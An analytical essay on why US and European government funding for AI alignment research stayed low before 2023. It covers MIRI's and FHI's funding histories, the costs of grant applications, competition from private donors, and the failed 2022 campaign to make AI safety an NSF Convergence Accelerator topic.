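The institute's publication record would have been a problem in any case. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had once seen publishing in the ordinary academic style as a way to gain credibility. He changed his mind in 2011, partly because the blog posts of co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had more readers than the journals did. Giving academic publishing less priority was the institute's own choice. It was a sensible way to find readers, but it gave grant reviewers less evidence for judging the institute's work.

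The reaction of Open Philanthropy, a friendly funder, gives some idea of how grant reviewers might have responded. In 2016 it examined MIRI's research mainly through detailed reviews of individual papers, chosen from five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy. It gave $500,000 despite strong reservations. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), its staff at the time were not convinced that MIRI's approach was worth more than other kinds of safety research, and they found the technical quality hard to judge. In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75m over three years.

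MIRI's core proposals would probably have done badly with an NSF panel in 2016, because the panel would have had less time and been less sympathetic from the start. One of the five results, on how a theorem-proving program can reason about its own reliability, was among the exceptions. It had appeared at an established theorem-proving conference, and specialists could have assessed it in the usual way.

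### Public grants at Oxford and Cambridge

Unlike MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute had a university behind it, and it won public money from the start. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The staff produced what the grant required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more.

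Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, writes that academic funders prefer subjects that have prestige, a track record and a clear target, and that fit clearly within one discipline. The institute began with none of these advantages. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

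The European Research Council made the largest public award, a €2m Advanced Grant to Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, announced in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). The project was to find a better guide than the precautionary principle for decisions about speculative but possibly catastrophic risks. Machine intelligence was part of one of its three case studies, alongside geoengineering and biotechnology, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The publications listed in CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* include Bostrom's paper on whether some technologies could make civilisation fragile by default, and another on dangerous information in biotechnology.

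The grant therefore funded research on catastrophic risk, with AI as one example, and little or no technical alignment research. But it does show that a senior professor could win a prestigious public grant for a subject that many academics considered odd. The Future of Humanity Institute presented the award as a way to continue its existing work on existential risk.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) reports that by March 2017 academic grants supplied most of the institute's roughly £1m a year. Some of these grants came from private foundations such as the Leverhulme Trust, so the public share was smaller than the term "academic grants" suggests. Open Philanthropy also worried that the junior researchers got little attention from anyone resembling a principal investigator. One person at the institute could attract a €2m grant, and a number of others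 depended on him.

University membership could also become an obstacle. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute belonged to a university that any British or European funder would have accepted, but the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. The institute closed in April 2024.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was also based at a university, but it paid for a comparable project, *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*, with private money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

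### The professors outside the count

All these headcounts leave out people who could have worked on alignment but had not taken it up, and they may also undercount those already working on it. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that safety research had grown faster in universities than in the newer organisations tied to effective altruism. If so, the total could be much higher than his model's estimate.

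Counting only alignment researchers also leaves out a larger group, the many American professors of machine learning, robotics and software verification who already had the posts, grants offices and publications to apply. Some could have led an alignment project without having to learn much. When FLI offered academics money for AI safety in 2015, it received roughly 300 applications, although the field then had perhaps one or two dozen technical researchers.

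This is a serious objection to premise 1. Plenty of people in the United States could have led a public grant on alignment, so the premise can hold only for those who already wanted to. But that does not mean the safety researchers were to blame. A roboticist who had never considered alignment was not withholding a proposal. She might have written one if an agency had issued a call, which was up to the agency, or if somebody in the field had persuaded her that the problem was interesting and tractable.

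People in the field saw the need for more principal investigators in mainstream AI. In February 2017 Farquhar urged them to develop some who could take forward the agenda of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that described safety problems in terms machine learning researchers would recognise. Training them took years. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for example, was a doctoral student when he and his colleagues published their game between a human and a robot in 2016, and he did not start his own group at MIT until 2021. A field that barely existed in 2014 could not have trained many professors of its own by 2022, whatever its members thought of government grants.

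### Why so many worked outside universities

For the field's founders, working outside a university was largely a choice. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and that outside faculty members on appointment panels limited whom they could hire. In a comment on Open Philanthropy's 2011 notes, a Singularity Institute staff member described a plan for a group of scientists who wouldn't have to teach or apply for grants. Anyone who thought the problem urgent and academia slow might reasonably have preferred that arrangement. Losing easy access to public grants was a foreseeable consequence, but it may not have seemed a serious one while private donors were funding the work.

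People who joined the field later had less choice. The 80 people in the last employer row for 2022 were mostly independent researchers, participants in training programmes and students. Very few could have obtained a faculty post even if they had wanted one. An independent researcher could have asked a university or non-profit to host a project, as NSF recommended, but would usually have needed a senior person there to lead it. Of the 81 company employees, some had left universities or could have had academic careers, while others were engineers who were never likely to become professors.

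Until about 2016, a few people at two institutions could shape the whole field, so the founders' preferences probably explain a good part of the shortage of eligible applicants in that period. Those preferences explain less of the shortage in 2022, because most newcomers were too junior to lead a public grant wherever they worked.

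## Whether private money was the easier choice

The second premise of the supply-side explanation is that eligible researchers didn't apply for government funding because private money was easier to get. This premise concerns the 10 to 25 people in the field who could plausibly have led an NSF grant in 2022, and even fewer before then. Private money probably was easier for most of them to get, but it is much less certain that this kept them from applying for public money.

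### What a public proposal costs to write

The forum post that invited safety researchers to seek public grants together cites two estimates of how long a proposal takes. Australian researchers spent 34 working days on each one, while American lead investigators spent 116 hours and co-investigators spent 55. Both estimates come from surveys, but neither survey covered computer scientists.

The American figure for time spent on grant applications comes from *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), which surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in late 2012 about their latest proposal to NSF, NASA or the National Institutes of Health. On average, the lead investigator spent 116 hours and the other investigators spent 55 hours combined, for a total of 171 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days. The answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 97 hours for the lead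 investigator alone. A British blog post, *How long does it take to write a research grant application*, doubted the total because the sample was small and an earlier British study had found an average of 12 days.

The Australian figure is also a total for the team. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 285 health researchers who had applied to the country's main medical funder in March 2012. The lead researcher spent 27 days on a new proposal and 21 days on a resubmitted one. These proposals were 80 to 120 pages long, and about nine of those pages contained the key science. NSF normally limits the main project description to 15 pages, so the American survey is the better guide to what an alignment researcher would have faced.

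More recent British figures are a little higher than the American ones. For *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants to the medical and engineering research councils in 2022 and 2023. The median lead investigator spent 25 days on an application and the median co-investigator six, though only 9% of the applicants they contacted about this stage replied. They also cite a study of the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, in which applicants spent 27 days on a single-stage application and 43 on a multi-stage one.

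Applicants then had to wait. According to the National Science Foundation's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023), the agency decided between 61% and 78% of proposals within six months each year from 2012 to 2021. A researcher who needed to hire someone by the autumn could not rely on an application sent in the spring.

### Hours per award

Most proposals fail, so the cost of winning a grant is higher than the cost of applying for one. NSF's computer science directorate funded between 21% and 25% of proposals in each of those ten years, and 23% overall from 2014 to 2021. If each proposal takes 171 hours, the expected time per award is

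171 ÷ 0.23 = 743 hours.

The lead investigator's share is 504 hours, or nearly 13 forty-hour weeks. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since researchers reuse material from failed proposals. In Australia, a resubmission took about a quarter less time than a new proposal but was less likely to succeed.

Newcomers face worse odds. Of the 35 researchers in the American survey who had won a grant in the previous three years and applied again, 17 succeeded. Only one of the 15 without a recent grant did. The samples are very small, but von Hippel and von Hippel use them to argue that when an agency funds 20% of proposals, applicants without current funding succeed about 12% of the time. At that rate, applicants spend 1,425 hours on proposals for each award. An established roboticist who added alignment to her research would have avoided most of this disadvantage, but a new professor known only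 for alignment would have faced all of it.

Comparable figures for private safety grants are scarce. According to a recollection in the forum post on public grants, two pages were sometimes enough and an answer came in a few months. The process is even lighter for Astralis Foundation's 2026 call for policy research, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. The foundation promises an initial application of under an hour, a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. On the generous assumptions that a private application before 2023 took 20 hours and one in five succeeded, each award would have taken 100 hours of applying. Private money would have taken as much time per award as NSF's only if the success rate had been below 3%.

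Even with short forms, though, applicants can spend a lot of time for each grant awarded. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian funder of health services research that tried short forms in 2012 and 2013. Applicants spent about seven days on a proposal and heard back in six to eight weeks, but the funder supported only 6% to 16% of eligible proposals in each round. Counting the unsuccessful proposals, applicants spent about 620 hours for each grant of roughly AU$60,000 to AU$75,000.

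| Route | Hours per application | Success rate | Hours per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF computer science, average applicant | 171 | 23% | 743 |
| NSF, applicant without current funding | 171 | 12% | 1,425 |
| British research councils, one co-investigator | 217 | 23% | 943 |
| Australian short-form health grants | 57 | 9% | 620 |
| Private safety grant (invented figures) | 20 | 20% | 100 |

The British figure is the sum of the two medians at seven hours a day, and the Australian figure is based on eight hours a day. Neither figure is precise enough to rank the public funders against each other.

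Safety donors could offer better odds than the Australian funder because, for several years, they had more money than projects they wanted to support. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a forum post from July 2023, says that grantmakers had generally been able to fund everything they found promising and still have money left. Researchers whose work appealed to them may have had a success rate well above one in five.

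The public route was still worth the effort for anyone without that option. NSF's average research grant in 2021 was about $198,000 a year for about three years, or $594,000 in total. At a notional $100 an hour, 743 hours cost $74,000, an eighth of the award. Pollitt and colleagues found a similar ratio in Britain, where applying for and reviewing grants cost 13% of the money awarded.

NSF also had a quicker route. Its EAGER grants (Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research) support early work on untested but potentially transformative ideas. Much alignment research fits that description, and NSF staff can review the proposals without outside experts. The computer science directorate funded 533 of the 734 EAGER proposals it considered from 2017 to 2021, or 73%. Applicants normally discuss the idea with a programme officer first, which weeds out many hopeless proposals, so someone approaching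 NSF for the first time had a lower chance than 73%. But an eligible researcher put off by the ordinary process could at least have discussed an idea with a programme officer.

### What donors offered academics

The largest private grants to academics paid for whole research centres. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called it the foundation's biggest grant to the field up to then. Russell's co-investigators and collaborators were seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, so the grant supported much of the small group who could have led an NSF project on alignment.

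Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) lists a further $200,000 for research by graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years. That is about $2.4m a year, 12 times the size of NSF's average research grant.

The terms were attractive too. A normal NSF proposal sets out a project for reviewers to judge. Open Philanthropy (2016) listed topics that the Berkeley centre might pursue, including how to learn human values from text and video, but justified the grant mainly by its confidence in Russell and the value of having such a centre. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he wanted to support groups largely for their leadership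 and mission because the field was young and its future uncertain. Such funding suits a professor whose research questions are likely to change in the next three years.

Donors also supported doctoral students and postdocs through fellowships, and individuals through small grants. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* compared the AI safety grants made by the two main funders in 2022. Open Philanthropy made 53, with a median of $239,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller effective altruist fund that supports many individuals, made 135, with a median of $19,000.

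The difference in size matters more to a professor than to an independent researcher. Matching one average NSF award would take 31 median grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, but only two or three from Open Philanthropy. If each private award required the assumed 100 hours, the small grants would take about 3,100 hours in total and the large ones about 250. A professor who needed to pay several students for three years therefore saved time only if she could get a large grant, which depended partly on whether the grantmakers knew and trusted her.

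Another commenter on the 2023 post had heard that wealthy individuals were approaching a few AI safety professors who had no good way to spend the money. A third guessed that these professors were already supervising as many students as they could. If so, an NSF grant would have been of little use to them, even if applying had been quick. This is hearsay from just after the period, but the most plausible way for private money to have kept eligible professors from applying is that it already covered all the research they had time to supervise.

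In 2016 Russell was not yet in that position. He estimated that his centre could spend $1.5m to $2m in its first year and eventually about $7m a year, while Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1m a year.

### Overhead and the university's interests

A grant pays for direct costs, such as salaries, students' stipends and equipment, and usually for part of the university's overhead, or indirect costs. Overhead covers things that no single project can be billed for, such as buildings, libraries, electricity and the grants office. NSF pays both, with overhead at the university's negotiated rate.

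Rates above 50% are common at large American research universities, while many foundations pay far less. Take a project with $500,000 in direct costs. At an illustrative federal rate of 55%, the university receives another $275,000 towards overhead. A foundation that pays 10% adds only $50,000, so the university has to find $225,000 elsewhere or do without. (Real calculations exclude some direct costs, such as large equipment, which narrows the gap a little.)

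The researcher's interest can be the opposite of her university's. If each funder offers a fixed total of $500,000, the federal grant leaves her $323,000 for research and the foundation's leaves her $455,000. She therefore has good reason to prefer the foundation, even though her dean has reason to want her to apply to NSF.

Universities can take grants into account when they hire and promote, which gives professors a reason to apply even though deans can't make them. In a survey of British applicants by Pollitt and colleagues, 79% said that applying helped them fulfil the expectations of their role. A junior professor with a generous private donor might therefore have applied for a public grant anyway. This pressure weakens the second premise for academics. It did not affect researchers at non-profits, who could live on donations for years without anyone at work expecting them to get a federal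 grant.

### Crowding out

Private money crowded out public grants only if researchers would have sent government agencies more proposals without that money. They might have sent few anyway.

Economists have mostly studied the reverse, whether government money displaces private spending on research. Some studies find that it does, while others find that public grants attract further private money, perhaps because other funders take an award as a sign that experts thought well of the work. Neither result applies easily to alignment, where private money is supposed to have displaced government money and the researcher decides which to seek.

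Russell's own funding is more direct evidence, and it counts against crowding out, because the field's best-connected academic sought a large public grant at the same time as the largest private one. When Open Philanthropy assessed his centre, he had also applied to NSF for an Expeditions grant, one of its largest awards in computer science, worth roughly $7m to $10m over ten years. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust.

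His case also shows that private money can arrive sooner than government money. NSF's final deadline for the Expeditions grant was in January 2017, with a decision at least a few months later. Open Philanthropy's staff knew that these grants were very competitive and decided not to wait. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, so the private grant let him start perhaps a year earlier than an NSF grant could have.

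Professors often hold both kinds of grant, as with the Berkeley papers that NSF and Open Philanthropy both supported. A laboratory may use a donor's money for unusual early work and a federal grant for work that reviewers recognise, and each grant makes the other easier to win. For professors, the second premise therefore probably means only slightly fewer applications. For example, a professor with a full laboratory might not have written a third or fourth proposal.

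The order of events also counts against the premise. In 2014 the narrowly defined field already received almost no public money, but private money came to only $1.75m. Donors cannot have lured researchers away from the agencies with money they had not yet given. The big increases in private money came later, with the Berkeley centre in 2016 and Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI in 2017.

The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was worried about recurring cash shortages as late as 2011. This is evidence against the view that $1.75m from donors was enough to keep a field of 17 or 18 people from looking elsewhere. The lack of eligible principal investigators better explains why government funding was low in the early years. Crowding out by private money can at most help explain why it stayed low after 2016, when the field had more professors and much more to spend.

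The lack of government funding may also have attracted private money, rather than resulted from it. Open Philanthropy chose its causes partly by how little attention and money others were giving them. Karnofsky called AI risk "highly neglected", and gave the shortage of other funders as one reason to make it a priority in 2016. If donors look for subjects that governments ignore, those subjects will have a lot of private money and little public money even if no researcher changes her plans. The pattern that seems to support crowding out would then result from how donors chose their causes.

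Karnofsky also wrote that some government funders were interested in the area but seemed to operate "under heavy constraints", which he did not specify. The remark implies that in 2016 the field's main donor saw the agencies as at least part of the obstacle.

The two accounts are compatible. Donors may have entered the field because governments were absent, and their money may then have removed the researchers' reason to seek government funding. A change in private funding would help separate these effects if its causes were unrelated to alignment research and to the government's view of it.

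### When private money tightened

The Future Fund ended when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. By July 2023, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that grantmakers were short of money rather than good projects, and that one recent round had drawn far more promising applications than it could fund. The post relied mostly on word of mouth, but commenters from the Long-Term Future Fund and from organisations that needed money agreed. Some of them blamed FTX for both the shortage of money and the number of people seeking it, because its easy money had drawn in many new people before it disappeared. Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had raised its standards for grants after the collapse, citing the smaller total available.

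If easy private money had been holding back applications for public funding, those applications should have risen once private money ran short. There was little sign of a rush in the discussion. One commenter asked why nobody was talking about public funding, and said they had heard more calls for regulation than for government research money. Application counts from NSF would not show whether the shortage had an effect, because NSF opened its first safety programme in the same year. A rise could have come from that programme, from the shortage, or from the release of ChatGPT, which brought many more people into the subject. Most of those short of money were individuals and small groups who could not readily have applied to NSF, so the shortage barely affected the researchers who could have chosen public money instead.

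Two years later, some people in the field still thought it was neglecting public funders. SamuelK complained in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025) that EU tenders worth millions went to the usual consultants because safety organisations weren't applying. He works in EU procurement support and was offering help with applications, so he may have been inclined to see missed opportunities. Private money had also become easier to find again by then. In 2025, Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40m in five months on a single call for technical safety research, and encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply.

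The writer of the forum post on public grants makes the same complaint about the field's habits. He or she calls safety researchers "absolutely spoiled" by donors who require so little on an application form, and compares this with filling in 70 pages in a team of 12 and then being rejected without a good explanation. The post is good evidence that people inside the field found private money easier. However, it dates from well after 2022, and it gives an impression without measuring how many proposals went unwritten.

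The same writer's strongest argument for applying is that officials who are new to a subject learn what good work looks like from the first proposals they fund, so later applicants with different ideas seem odd by comparison. If that is right, a professor who turned to a donor before 2023 because it saved her 600 hours made a sensible decision for her own laboratory, but the agencies lost a chance to become familiar with alignment research. That loss mainly hurt researchers who applied later, and she had little reason to consider it.

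## Distrust of government money and government attention

The third premise of the supply-side explanation is that some researchers did not want government involved in the field. People did voice such distrust, but for different reasons. Some feared that official attention would bring regulation before anyone knew what to regulate. Some feared that it would start a race between governments to build advanced AI. Others doubted that public grants produce good research.

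Only the doubt about research quality is a direct reason to turn down a grant. A professor who fears early regulation can take NSF money for a paper on robot learning without making regulation noticeably more likely. Someone who fears a race has reason to avoid generals and intelligence officials, but a routine computer science award involves neither. Both fears are better reasons not to press for a dedicated programme, because campaigning for one means persuading officials that AI is important and possibly dangerous.

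### Premature regulation

In 2015 Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, considered whether supporting work on AI risk could lead to premature regulation. Its staff thought it was too early to campaign for regulation because people understood the risks and policy options so poorly. But they guessed that their support was more likely to prevent bad regulation than to cause it, because governments might regulate AI whatever donors did, and would probably do it better if someone had already thought about the options. They thought technical research was "particularly unlikely" to increase regulation. It could draw attention to safety problems, but other people would probably see less need for rules if computer scientists seemed to be taking the risks seriously.

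In 2016, Karnofsky believed that efforts to draw attention to AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage. He thought this could lead to regulation that slowed the development of useful systems or drove research underground or abroad, and that AI researchers who opposed such rules might become hostile to any discussion of the risks. He was also wary of paying people to study the misuse of AI, since they would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible.

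These warnings were about publicity and policy work and gave academics no reason to avoid NSF. Open Philanthropy itself later helped fund NSF's 2023 safety programme, which fits this reading. The warnings may still have had an indirect effect, since a field whose main donor advises caution about publicity is less likely to lobby for public money. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

### A race between governments

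Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expressed the fear of a race in an online discussion that MIRI published in November 2021. He thought national-security officials might be able to convince their foreign counterparts that stealing and running the code of a very advanced AI was as bad as a nuclear attack. But he asked people to talk to him at length before trying anything like this, because he could easily see it backfiring. He was not sure that the field should invite more attention from these officials.

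A participant then asked about stirring up public fear of AI research. Yudkowsky replied that opportunistic officials might use the fear to argue that their own country should build the technology first. He added that the public might decide to trust only a government project, and he considered government "much more hopeless" than DeepMind and harder to improve.

Yudkowsky was discussing who might end up controlling a system that could kill everyone, not research grants. That worry has little to do with a programme officer in NSF's computer science directorate. It applies more to DARPA and IARPA, because they serve the military and the intelligence agencies.

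His views on publication matter more for grants. He wanted to run machine learning projects with a few vetted people and publish nothing. He also wished DeepMind would let its researchers keep discoveries private without harming their careers, because he thought each published advance shortened the time left before someone built a dangerous system. Science agencies mostly pay for work that other people can read, so anyone who shared this view had a good reason to avoid them and most university posts.

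### The 2022 campaign for an NSF topic

The field debated public money most fully in early 2022, when a few people tried to persuade NSF to make AI safety a topic of its Convergence Accelerator. Each year, the programme chooses a few topics and funds multidisciplinary teams, with partners outside universities, to produce something useful to society.

On 13 December 2021, NSF asked for ideas for the 2023 topics (NSF 2021). Anyone interested could respond until 28 February 2022, including universities, companies, non-profits and local governments. NSF asked them what social need the topic would meet, which disciplines and organisations would take part, and what they could deliver in three years. It planned to invite up to 12 respondents for further discussion, fund workshops on promising ideas, and then choose the topics.

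Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher whose work the programme had funded, told an AI safety email list about the request. She wrote that a large group had sent coordinated answers to the same request a couple of years earlier. In her account, this led NSF to choose disinformation as one of its two topics for 2021 and to spend $9m on it. She thought AI safety could succeed in the same way. Even if NSF chose something else, the answers might persuade its programme managers that the subject was important, which could help later applicants.

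Evan R. Murphy turned her message into a public appeal, *Action*, on 20 January 2022. He asked readers to fill in a short form and promised to send them a few small tasks before the deadline. He expected some to worry that talking to governments about AI could backfire, so he quoted Yudkowsky's warning. His quotation stopped just before the doubt about inviting attention from national-security officials. Murphy considered the worry valid in general but irrelevant here, because NSF grants were unlikely to directly affect policy or regulation.

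### Objections from within the field

Most of the criticism that followed was about research quality and whether the money was needed. The commenter Larks, who feared that academics in neighbouring fields would get most of the grants, also questioned the programme's scale, since it had only $12.5m while NSF spent about $8.5bn a year. Larks thought NSF was unlikely to spend even 2% of its budget, $170m, on AI safety in 2023, and that even if researchers had $170m worth of good proposals, existing donors could fund them all.

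Larks could imagine private money running short only if all the big donors decided that AI safety was unimportant. Larks thought that decision would be reasonable, because the donors would probably have come across good arguments against funding the field. Larks overlooked the possibility of a donor going bankrupt, as the Future Fund's parent company did ten months later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish their ideas, thought the NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. He gave five reasons in what he called a very rough outline.

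He argued first that the field already had so much money that even a substantial NSF contribution would add little. Judging by the topics NSF did choose, success would have brought in about $10m for a first phase, which is modest next to the roughly eight times as much that Open Philanthropy alone allocated in 2021. He also saw no substantial chance that the surplus would end in the next few years, but by July 2023 grantmakers were turning down promising projects. This objection is closer to the argument about easy private money than to distrust.

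Over the years, Habryka had talked to several people at alignment and effective altruist organisations who had accepted money from NSF or other agencies. He believed they had "regretted it in every instance" because it had distorted their research. His claim is hard to check because he gave no names or examples, and people who regretted taking the money may have been more likely to talk about it. The grant-driven detours at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute give the claim some support, but the alignment papers that NSF helped to fund at Berkeley are evidence against it.

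He also argued that agencies like NSF had derailed whole fields by distorting their incentives, and gave nanotechnology as an example. He did not explain the case, but the usual story is that the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word in the 1980s for machines that would build things atom by atom. The US government then set up a national nanotechnology programme in 2000, with a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and most of the money went to chemists and materials scientists doing other nanoscale research. Whether this derailed the field depends on whether Drexler's machines were feasible, which prominent chemists denied.

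The comparison supports the fear that a large programme can change what a field's name means, but a $10m topic is far smaller than the nanotechnology programme. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Habryka's first one, because if NSF's money was too small to add much to the total, it was also less likely to redirect the field. Both claims can hold only if NSF's prestige, rather than its money, would have changed what researchers chose to work on.

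Habryka's remaining objections were more general. He expected NSF's involvement to attract hostile people, whom he did not identify, who would distract and disrupt the field. He also worried that prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI could encourage a race to build it, and thought it plausible that publishing *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, had been bad for the world. He stressed that he was unsure about this. The worry applies equally to private money, since a privately funded centre under a famous Berkeley professor also made the subject more prestigious.

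### New researchers and legitimacy

Murphy accepted that NSF would waste some of the money, but thought the chance of more good research was worth it. He pointed out that the surplus of private money might not last until 2023, when any NSF grants would arrive. He was also encouraged by the federal government's 2019 plan for AI research, which discussed value alignment.

Dori-Hacohen mainly hoped that researchers outside the field would learn about AI safety because there was funding for it, and that some would move into the field. She and Larks both expected many of the grants to go to outsiders, but she thought this would grow the field and Larks thought it would dilute it. They were probably right about who would get the money, since each topic NSF chose supported 15 or 16 teams, and only 10 to 25 people in the field could plausibly have led an NSF project in 2022.

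It is much harder to judge whether these outsiders would have done useful work. A specialist in software verification might have needed only a few months to learn what alignment researchers wanted. Another applicant might simply have added the word "safety" to an existing project. The result would have depended heavily on the reviewers, and Larks doubted that NSF would find reviewers who understood the problem.

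The other argument in favour was legitimacy. Even Larks agreed that NSF funding could significantly raise the field's prestige. Supporters thought an NSF grant would serve as a credential, helping outsiders, including policymakers, take the research seriously. Some sceptics feared that this credential would settle the field's ideas too early. If academics adopted the current framing of alignment, they might take years to accept a better one developed outside the universities.

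As a compromise, Murphy suggested that the group ask NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. Most alignment researchers considered it useful, and he thought such concrete work would be harder to misdirect. The compromise might have reassured Larks, but it would have suited this programme badly, because NSF wanted topics that needed several disciplines and partners outside universities, and that could produce something useful to society in three years.

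### What NSF chose

NSF selected equitable water supply, chemical sensing and bio-inspired design as its three topics for 2023, and did not choose AI safety. For the first phase, it announced $9.8m for 15 teams working on water and $9.75m for another 15 working on bio-inspired design. HDIAC, a Defense Department information service, reported $10.4m for 16 teams in chemical sensing. The average was about $650,000 a team, with a chance of more in a second phase.

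AI safety came closer than this result suggests, because it reached the workshop stage. NSF awarded $93,856 for a meeting on provably safe and beneficial AI, held at Berkeley from 7 to 9 October 2022. The agency's public summary described the proposal as strong and the subject as promising but "very sparsely visited" by engineers and computer scientists.

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) organised the meeting. According to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, NSF would use the final report, along with one from a sister workshop on the ethical design of AI, to help it decide whether to create a grant programme worth up to $40m over three years. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) reported that 51 people attended and that it was his centre's first government-funded workshop.

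Judging by the agenda, NSF's requirements only partly changed the subject. Participants were to produce a research plan aimed at standards, processes and software, which is more practical than much alignment research. But they also discussed questions that alignment researchers cared about: how to keep AI systems safe as they become far more capable, whether people could build human-level AI from parts they understand, and how to secure the world's computers so that unsafe AI could not run on them. The emphasis on mathematical proof came from Russell, who had long favoured it, and not from NSF.

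Neither NSF nor the campaign's organisers seem to have published how many people answered the request. It is also unclear whether the campaign led to the Berkeley workshop, because Russell had applied for a large NSF grant in 2016 and already knew about the agency. The objections on the forum may have reduced support for the campaign, but they did not stop the idea from reaching NSF.

Losing at this stage is only weak evidence of what NSF thought of AI safety. If NSF invited the full 12 people for discussion and then chose three topics, an average idea had a one-in-four chance. Success would also have come too late to raise government funding before 2023.

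The earlier rounds mattered more for that. NSF asked the public for ideas before choosing its topics for 2020, 2021 and 2022. There is no obvious public record of alignment researchers campaigning in any of those rounds. Distrust could explain this, but ignorance is at least as likely. Dori-Hacohen knew how the process worked because she had benefited from it, while most people in the field had never held an NSF grant and had little reason to read the agency's letters.

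### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

At MIRI, reluctance to publish became official policy. In its *2018 Update* (2018), the institute said it would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

The policy followed from the kind of research MIRI was doing. Its staff wanted to find concepts clear enough to state the alignment problem precisely, and they worried that the same concepts might help others build more powerful AI. The update gives two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation but does not make computers faster, so a similar alignment idea would be safe to publish. But probability theory was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning, although nobody could have predicted this when mathematicians first developed it.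 MIRI thought its own ideas might turn out like either one, and that it could take years to find out which.

MIRI also thought that secrecy would speed up its research. Its staff had noticed that they avoided ideas they might not be able to share safely and thought more freely in closed meetings. They saw little value in publishing half-finished ideas, which took a long time to explain and interested few outsiders. They accepted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with the few outside researchers who wanted to see those ideas.

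This reasoning had little to do with government, and the policy applied to other safety researchers as much as to officials. But the policy was poorly suited to public grants, because reviewers want to see an applicant's publications and NSF expects the researchers it funds to publish significant findings.

MIRI also complained about academic standards, saying it knew of no AI journal or conference that would welcome a paper whose main result was that its authors were less confused than before. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated clearly, and a grant panel probably wouldn't have welcomed them either.

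The policy can explain only a little of the low government funding, because MIRI was small and the policy mainly closed off a source of funding that MIRI does not seem to have been using. From 2018 on, though, it is a clear case of MIRI, the field's oldest technical non-profit, making public money harder to get by its own choice.

### Whether distrust kept anyone from applying

Distrust lowered government funding only if it changed what eligible people did, but nearly all the evidence is about what people thought. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Murphy's appeal scored 20 points, Larks's first criticism 27, and Habryka's first comment 15. Murphy's replies scored between two and six. The sceptics evidently had considerable support, but the scores can't be read as numbers of people because experienced users' votes carry more weight. Murphy thought that many readers supported the campaign and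 that only a few rejected academic research altogether.

The best-known academics in the field behaved as though public money was acceptable. Russell and Bostrom both applied for large public grants, and the laboratories at Berkeley and Texas took money from military research offices. Habryka's evidence shows that some people in the field had applied for public grants and won them. Their distrust came afterwards, so it could only have stopped them from applying again.

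The people who expressed the strongest doubts were mostly not in a position to apply for government funding. Habryka ran a forum, and Yudkowsky worked at an institute that published little. But they may have influenced others. A young researcher who respected them could have decided against an academic career partly because of their doubts. People who decide not to apply leave no record, so the effect could be larger than it looks.

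Even so, the direct effect was probably small because so few people were eligible. Suppose 25 people were eligible in 2022 and distrust kept a quarter of them from applying, which seems a high share given how the best-known ones behaved. At NSF's overall success rate of 22%, the six or so missing proposals would have brought in about $700,000 on average, or one or two awards of the $500,000 size assumed in the earlier example.

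Distrust could have done more damage by discouraging people from asking the government for a programme than by discouraging them from applying for grants. A programme would have involved far more money, and people who could not apply for grants could still ask for one. The 2022 campaign is the only well-documented case, and its idea reached NSF despite the critics.

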